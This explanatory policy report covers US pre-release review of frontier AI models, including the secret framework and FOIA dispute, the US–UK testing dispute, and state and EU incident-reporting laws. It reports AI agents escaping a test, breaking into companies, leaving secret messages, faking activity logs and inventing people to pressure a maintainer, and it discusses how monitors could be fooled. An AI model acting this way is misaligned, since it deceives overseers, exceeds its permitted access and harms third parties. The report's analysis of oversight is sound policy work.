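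The White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google already did, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August. Attending did not commit them to a review, and the administration has not said which companies are taking part.

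### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents to CBS News for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see it. The order does not require the framework to be published.

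Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

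By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages showed that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions, but very little else.

The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that government lawyers had to supply:

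- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump shelved the earlier version. The government gave this as its record on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

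The index is the best public evidence of how the process works in practice. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that companies propose customers and officials clear them. The messages also show that the government was clearing partners well before the framework was complete. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, though the index does not identify the companies or models.

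Protect Democracy had also requested the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle, but the index lists none. The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and would expose confidential business information and internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it examined.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

The *Wall Street Journal* relied on unnamed sources when it reported in June that CAISI had paused publishing. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office also helped develop the new framework, was one of the officials who ordered the pause. Some of his colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

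Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the *Journal* for the halt, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, also relied on press reports when he asked the Commerce Department to explain it. Their letters therefore do not independently confirm the halt. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the halt as one of a series of restrictions. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

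CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models after June. In the joint July report, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was better at this than GLM-5.2, which as of June had been the best at hacking among models whose weights anyone can download. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and new draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

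This suggests that the restriction mainly affects reports on American models, which the new classified process is most likely to cover. It may also affect some reports on Chinese models, because Khanna complained that CAISI would not publish findings on how those models manipulate content.

### Should the rules be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of the review secret. Publishing detailed tests could show attackers which hacking methods the NSA considers most dangerous. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. Companies may also share unreleased models and customer lists more readily if they know rivals will not see them. If the list of trusted partners were public, thieves would know where to look for a powerful hacking model before its release.

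These reasons apply to the tests, the results and the partners' names. They are much less convincing for details of the procedure, such as how long the NSA director may take to decide or what an organisation must do to become a partner. A small developer outside the process cannot find out how to prepare for it.

Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold. They can ask during development, but by then they may have spent heavily on training. The LessWrong post adds that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the people who build a model may never learn the standard their employer has to meet.

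Outsiders also cannot judge whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would add time and cost, but it would keep sensitive details secret and leave final decisions with the government.

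Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other.

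The most serious dispute is over whether companies can refuse a review in practice. Ropes & Gray expects a voluntary scheme with many participants could become a standard everyone has to meet. The Center for American Progress argues that this has already happened, because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports that argument but does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both events came before the framework was complete. Unless the government publishes the framework, outsiders cannot check whether a company that declines a review faces any consequences.

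The government needs little legal authority to review companies' models if they can refuse, but a great deal if they cannot. A separate article on Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The order does not rely on an existing statute, though members of Congress have since introduced bills on dangerous models. The earlier Just Security article, by contrast, argues that the order lays a sound foundation for mandatory reviews and that the administration's mistake was to leave them voluntary.

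## Which government gets to test a model first?

The US government is in the best position to test frontier models first, because most of the leading developers are American and it can put pressure on them. UK AISI has tested many of the same models before release, but only because the companies agreed. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI did. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October. The dispute did not settle whether allied governments should each test a model or rely on one another's results.

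### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1's safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company said only "a set of US organisations" could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to include international partners.

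About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. In July UK AISI had caught the previous version, Mythos 5, inventing people to pressure a software maintainer. Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not link it to those findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), though some readers may have suspected retaliation. Other companies were still giving the institute unreleased models, and it tested OpenAI's Astra the week Mythos 5.1 came out.

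On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying that the developers were American and that the White House had followed the same policy with each new frontier model. The official also said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

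Some coverage made this sound like a permanent ban. Kelly (2026) began *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* by saying that the institute would not get access, although the request was only for it to wait.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

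Most of this story rests on unnamed officials, as the table shows.

| Point | On the record | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access | The *Financial Times* said that Anthropic had declined to submit it |
| Anthropic's reason | None given | Politico said that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House request |
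| The White House request | No reply from the White House; Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment | A senior US official described it to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The reversal | No immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic | The *Telegraph* reported it |

In a public statement in September, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

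The accounts are not fully consistent. Butcher writes that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing. But UK AISI could test Astra that same week, which is odd if the policy covered every new frontier model. US agencies may have finished testing Astra by then, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested. Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although Politico's report concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

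Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The gap was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### What was at stake

Britain had already learned how much it depended on Washington in June, when the US blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Keir Starmer's government spent days asking for an exemption. One source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Unlike the June order, which had legal force and cut off customers, the September request affected official testers, and the companies could in principle have refused it. But Anthropic had good reason to be careful, since the US government had taken its products off the market three months earlier.

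The White House had a serious argument for making Britain wait. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first, and the US wanted time to repair its own systems. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the executive order of June 2026 already gave the US government a preview of covered models before any other trusted partner. But a British test does not stop American agencies from using the same model to look for flaws. The argument is therefore strongest if British testers might leak the model, or might find weaknesses in American systems that the US would rather keep secret.

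Going first matters because testing takes time and companies have release dates. Suppose US agencies need 30 days and UK AISI needs three weeks. If both start on the same day, they finish within 30 days. If UK AISI has to wait until the US agencies finish, testing takes 51 days, and the company must either delay the release or go ahead without the British results. British testers did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. They could have tried Fable 5.1 once it was public, but its safeguards would have prevented them from seeing some of what the model could do.

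The United States also stood to lose a useful second opinion from UK AISI, which Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. CAISI had lost its director in July, the same month it published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI. The NSA may well be better than either body at judging hacking ability, but its review under the executive order does not cover biological weapons or the other hazards UK AISI tests for.

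Even after the reversal, Britain has no right to demand a model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as letting American developers share models without coming into conflict with the administration. Developers may still decide not to share them, and the White House could make the same request again.

### What institutes share with each other

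The closest form of cooperation is a joint test, in which two institutes examine the same model and compare results. The British and American institutes did this in 2024 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both institutes need access to the model, so a company or a government can block a joint test more easily than any other form of cooperation.

Institutes can share testing methods even when they have no model to test. UK AISI built Inspect, a software platform for running evaluations, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built another, Project Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, used both in a pilot exercise, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). With common software, one institute can repeat another's test and check whether the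 result is the same.

Staff exchanges pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to keep pushing a model that has refused a request. Findings about an unreleased model are more sensitive because they can contain the company's trade secrets and instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. An institute may therefore need the company's permission before sharing them with another government.

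Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI security on 13 October, two days after the *Telegraph* reported the American reversal. Under the new version, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do, new risks and ways of testing. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on common security standards.

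The two governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their announcement doesn't commit any company to giving either institute a model. Canada can learn a lot from British methods and findings, but UK AISI would have less to share if American developers stopped giving it models.

The announcement also doesn't mention the international network, although it covers the Five Eyes, the UN and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This omission is weak evidence about how well the network is working, but it suggests that the two governments prefer to share sensitive findings with close allies. The United States still shares some secrets with Britain this way. In December, for example, The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cyber agency on newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography.

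### One test or several?

Relying on one government's test saves work, because a company has to prepare only one unprotected version of its model and its engineers deal with one set of testers. It also means there are fewer places from which the model could leak. Testing by several governments gives more chances to find a hazard, and no country has to depend on another's honesty.

Suppose a test finds a given hazard 60% of the time. If a second test is equally good and its misses are unrelated to the first test's, both will miss the hazard 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so at least one will find it 84% of the time. A third such test would raise this to about 94%.

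Real testers share blind spots, so their misses are not independent. Let b be the share of hazards that neither tester could find, and suppose that each still finds 60% of all hazards. Each must then find 0.6/(1 − b) of the hazards that are possible to find, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − 0.6/(1 − b))²]

| Hazards that neither tester could find (b) | Chance that at least one tester finds a given hazard | Gain from the second test |
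|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 24 points |
| 20% | 75% | 15 points |
| 30% | 69% | 9 points |
| 40% | 60% | None |

When institutes share software and questions, testing becomes cheaper, but the testers also become more alike, which raises b. Institutes would do better to agree on how to score and report results while keeping some of their attack methods separate. They can even exceed 84% if each concentrates on what the other tends to miss. In 2025, for instance, CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI attacked the agent's safeguards against biological misuse.

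A second test also brings risks. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hazard, and each place that tests an unprotected model has a 1% chance of causing a damaging leak. Over 100 models, a fully independent second test would find 2.4 hazards the first missed and cause one leak. With b at 20%, it would find 1.5 hazards and still cause one leak. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the value of a second test depends on how different it is from the first.

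Testing can also cause harm without a leak. In July, agents in UK AISI's own tests acted against real people. But keeping a model away from Britain does little good if a hostile state can steal it from the developer. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, as saying that AI companies lack the security to prevent such theft.

Governments could also spend the money for a second test on a longer first one, which might find more hazards if both testers would use the same methods. But a longer test would not help a country that cannot see the results. The US keeps its hacking tests classified, and CAISI reportedly stopped publishing its reviews of American models in June, so Britain would have to trust whatever the US government chose to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research into verifiable audits, which would let others confirm that reported results are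 accurate. Such audits would make it easier to rely on another country's test, but they could not reveal a hazard the test had missed.

Independent analysis is also useful after an incident. UK AISI (2026) investigated why Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and Anthropic also analysed the model's behaviour itself. A government with only the company's account would find it harder to notice a mistake, and Anthropic had already withdrawn one explanation of its own incidents.

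It is probably better for governments to test models from friendly countries at the same time. If American agencies need a head start to repair critical systems, the company can set a release date that still leaves the British enough time to test.

### What the United States and China could share

The United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two governments had earlier met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

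An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese electricity company instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American server and concluded that the US government was responsible. A quick message could have explained what had happened and helped the victim stop the intrusion. But the US government could not have sent that message until it knew about the agents, and OpenAI itself took nine days to connect them with the break-in.

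Bucknall and colleagues examined how rivals could cooperate in four areas of AI safety without helping each other build more dangerous systems, revealing secrets or creating chances for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a country has used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side hides a backdoor in the checking tools |
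| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to suit its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A rival uses them to improve its own models |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of whether models can help build weapons | Testers reveal secret knowledge about weapons |

The paper judges verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not rule out cooperation on any of the four. It dates from April 2025, before models had broken into real companies, and it assesses the risks of cooperation more fully than the benefits.

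Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A method for cutting off an AI agent that escapes from a test might be suitable to share for the same reason. Other safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are less suitable because they also make models more useful.

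The incident channel would need rules about which incidents to report, how serious they must be, and who should receive the details. A report explaining how an agent escaped might show a rival how to attack the same software. The first message could therefore give only which systems the agent had reached, when it reached them, and whether it was still running.

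## What must companies report by law?

Developers of frontier models must report certain serious incidents to California and the European Union. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. California and New York also make large developers send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the American laws define an incident so narrowly that, according to a California official, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

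### California, New York and the EU

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about it.

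Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

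A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was too vague, and agreed changes with the legislature that aligned it with California's law. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency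 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

New York's law is stricter in other ways. A California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. A New York developer will have 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened, so it cannot delay the deadline by waiting for its own investigation to finish. New York also lets the office that receives the reports make rules requiring more information, and charges large developers for the office's costs.

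The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single death counts however the model contributed to it, whereas in California it counts only if it followed from tampering with the weights or a loss of control.

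The Act leaves the exact deadlines to the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) gives a range of two to 15 days, depending on severity. The chapter allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

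| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or running at least partly in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
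| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
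| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
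| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

California can fine a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, while the EU could fine it $300 million. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents in California, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. The American fines alone are unlikely to change a large company's behaviour. However, only the attorney general can seek them, and only by suing, and a public lawsuit could damage the company's reputation more than the fine would.

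### Enforcement so far

The first known accusation under SB 53 concerned a company's framework rather than an incident. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that the model had reached the "high risk" level for hacking and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

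California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. If that summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether no incidents qualified for reporting or companies failed to report them.

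In Europe, the AI Office has sent formal requests for information, as described earlier. New York's office cannot enforce anything until January.

### Would the July 2026 breaches have qualified?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides that definition into three parts and raises doubts about each.

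One condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reported that in late August an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings, which came out after Snow had spoken, make the case for deception much stronger.

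The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether agents would mislead OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exception for such tests probably does not apply.

The hardest part to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in far from mass injury or $1 billion of damage, and point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm. But the agents escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, and the law lists both as routes to catastrophe. The law does not specify how large an increase must be to count as material. Given the August findings, OpenAI arguably owed California a report, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

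The next table counts the deadlines from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

| Law | Was a report due? | To whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful, and Cal OES says no | Cal OES | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Doubtful, for the same reasons | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, if the breach was serious enough and the rules cover these models | The AI Office | 25 July |

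The reporting periods may have started earlier, on 26 May, when an OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as discovering a critical safety incident, California's deadline was 10 June, a month before the break-in, and New York's would have been 29 May. But neither law specifies whether a company has discovered an incident when one team knows about it and the managers responsible do not. Hugging Face's earlier detection of the attack would not have started either reporting period, because both depend on what the developer knows.

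Under the EU Code, the five-day deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. European officials first heard of the attack from a blog post when OpenAI went public on 21 July, but this does not prove that the company missed the deadline. The main doubt is whether the Act covered the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never placed it on the EU market. Recital 97, which helps to interpret the Act, exempts models used only internally, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. Even if a report was due, the AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August.

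The break-ins by Anthropic's models fit the American definition less well. The models attacked real companies after explaining away the evidence or assuming they had permission, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they tricked Anthropic. If the Code covered these break-ins, Anthropic had to report them by 29 July, five days after identifying them. It told the public on 30 July, though it may have already told the AI Office privately.

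In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. The American laws don't count this as deception because they cover only deception of the model's developer, and the maintainer was an outsider.

Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI, and none of these incidents triggered California's law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Since Meta has not signed the Code, its only EU deadline is "without undue delay". In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, but SB 53 did not cover this incident either, according to Mission Local.

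### Near misses

Three of the four American categories of reportable incident cover only events that have already killed or hurt someone, so most reports under them will describe events that are already in the news. For example, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with them.

California nearly adopted a broader rule in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm through a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, or a critical failure of controls. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right that the agents' actions and the failed containment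 fit the list, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report's glossary defines an AI incident as an event with harmful consequences, so near misses do not count as incidents.

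Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Companies would also have to report model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is hurt. Deception alone would require a report, but incidents would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable. It would be hard for a company to judge what would surprise the government, since it may not know what the government already knows.

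*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, gives a more definite test for what counts as an incident. It suggests that before releasing a frontier model, a developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for every claim. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case, whether or not it causes harm.

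The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. Ortega modelled these steps on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, which also cover near misses.

If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that agents under test could not reach the internet, what its staff saw on 26 May would have weakened that claim. OpenAI would have had to give notice by 27 May, almost eight weeks before it told the public about the break-in, without anyone having to decide whether the agents were being deceptive. But Ortega's proposal applies only to models released to the public, though he notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

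The developer also writes the claims it will be judged against, so a company that makes precise claims will have more incidents to report than one that promises little. The agency would need to review each case at the start and reject vague ones.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks before or when it deploys the model. Both laws define deploying as making the model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a model internally for months, including to write its own software, and let outside testers examine it without having to publish this report.

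California and New York both require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another schedule. In California, the developer can choose any reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York a state office must agree to it.

Neither law specifies what the summary should contain, and the word "any" leaves a loophole. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only the risks they have assessed, and there is no minimum standard for the assessment, they have an incentive to do it badly or skip it. The published framework limits this somewhat, because a company must explain in it how it assesses internal risks and can be fined for ignoring it.

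An internal summary can cover a danger before it becomes an incident. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. None of the four incident categories covers a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm. If OpenAI had kept the finding to itself, California might have learned of it only in the next quarterly summary.

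The EU Code requires a company's report on a model to describe how the company uses it, including to develop and evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies in enough detail what companies should disclose about internal use, and proposed a list. They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. Under their proposal, most of the sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted outside evaluators, and the public would get a summary.

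| Subject | For the public | For regulators or trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | How the model differs from released ones, if necessary after a short delay | Details of how much computing power goes to internal models |
| Use | The general kinds of work the model does | Which training systems it works on, and how long it runs without human direction |
| Safety measures | How the company trains the model to behave well, and an outline of its monitoring | How particular monitors work, and the results of attempts to fool them |
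| Governance | An outline of the rules for staff and of how the company reviews them | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures as especially useful for the burden they impose. A company should explain:

- which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond;
- broadly how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones;
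- what safety measures it applies to them;
- what share of the changes to its systems for training frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these is important because a misaligned model with access to those systems could tamper with its successors. But publishing a figure for computing power might lead rivals to speed up their own internal AI research, which is one reason to give the details only to regulators.

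The paper recommends a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. Reports tied to releases would miss uses that do not contribute to a particular product. The paper accepts that outsiders may be unable to check the reports, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That deterrent is weak if nobody outside the company sees the internal models, although California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

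The states may also fail to use what they receive. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but its section on sharing does not mention the internal summaries. New York can share both. In California, only staff who need to know may read reports on internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions because internal models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and because state agencies often lack the expertise to deal with it.

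### Federal law and California's next steps

Mission Local noted in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, which is why states have such a large role. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a conflict between the RAISE Act and the administration's wish for one federal law instead of a patchwork, since New York has added a 72-hour reporting deadline to California's 15-day one.

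The state laws differ less than this suggests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted such laws, and Arnold and Llerena report that all three use the same definition of a critical safety incident. A company could prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states.

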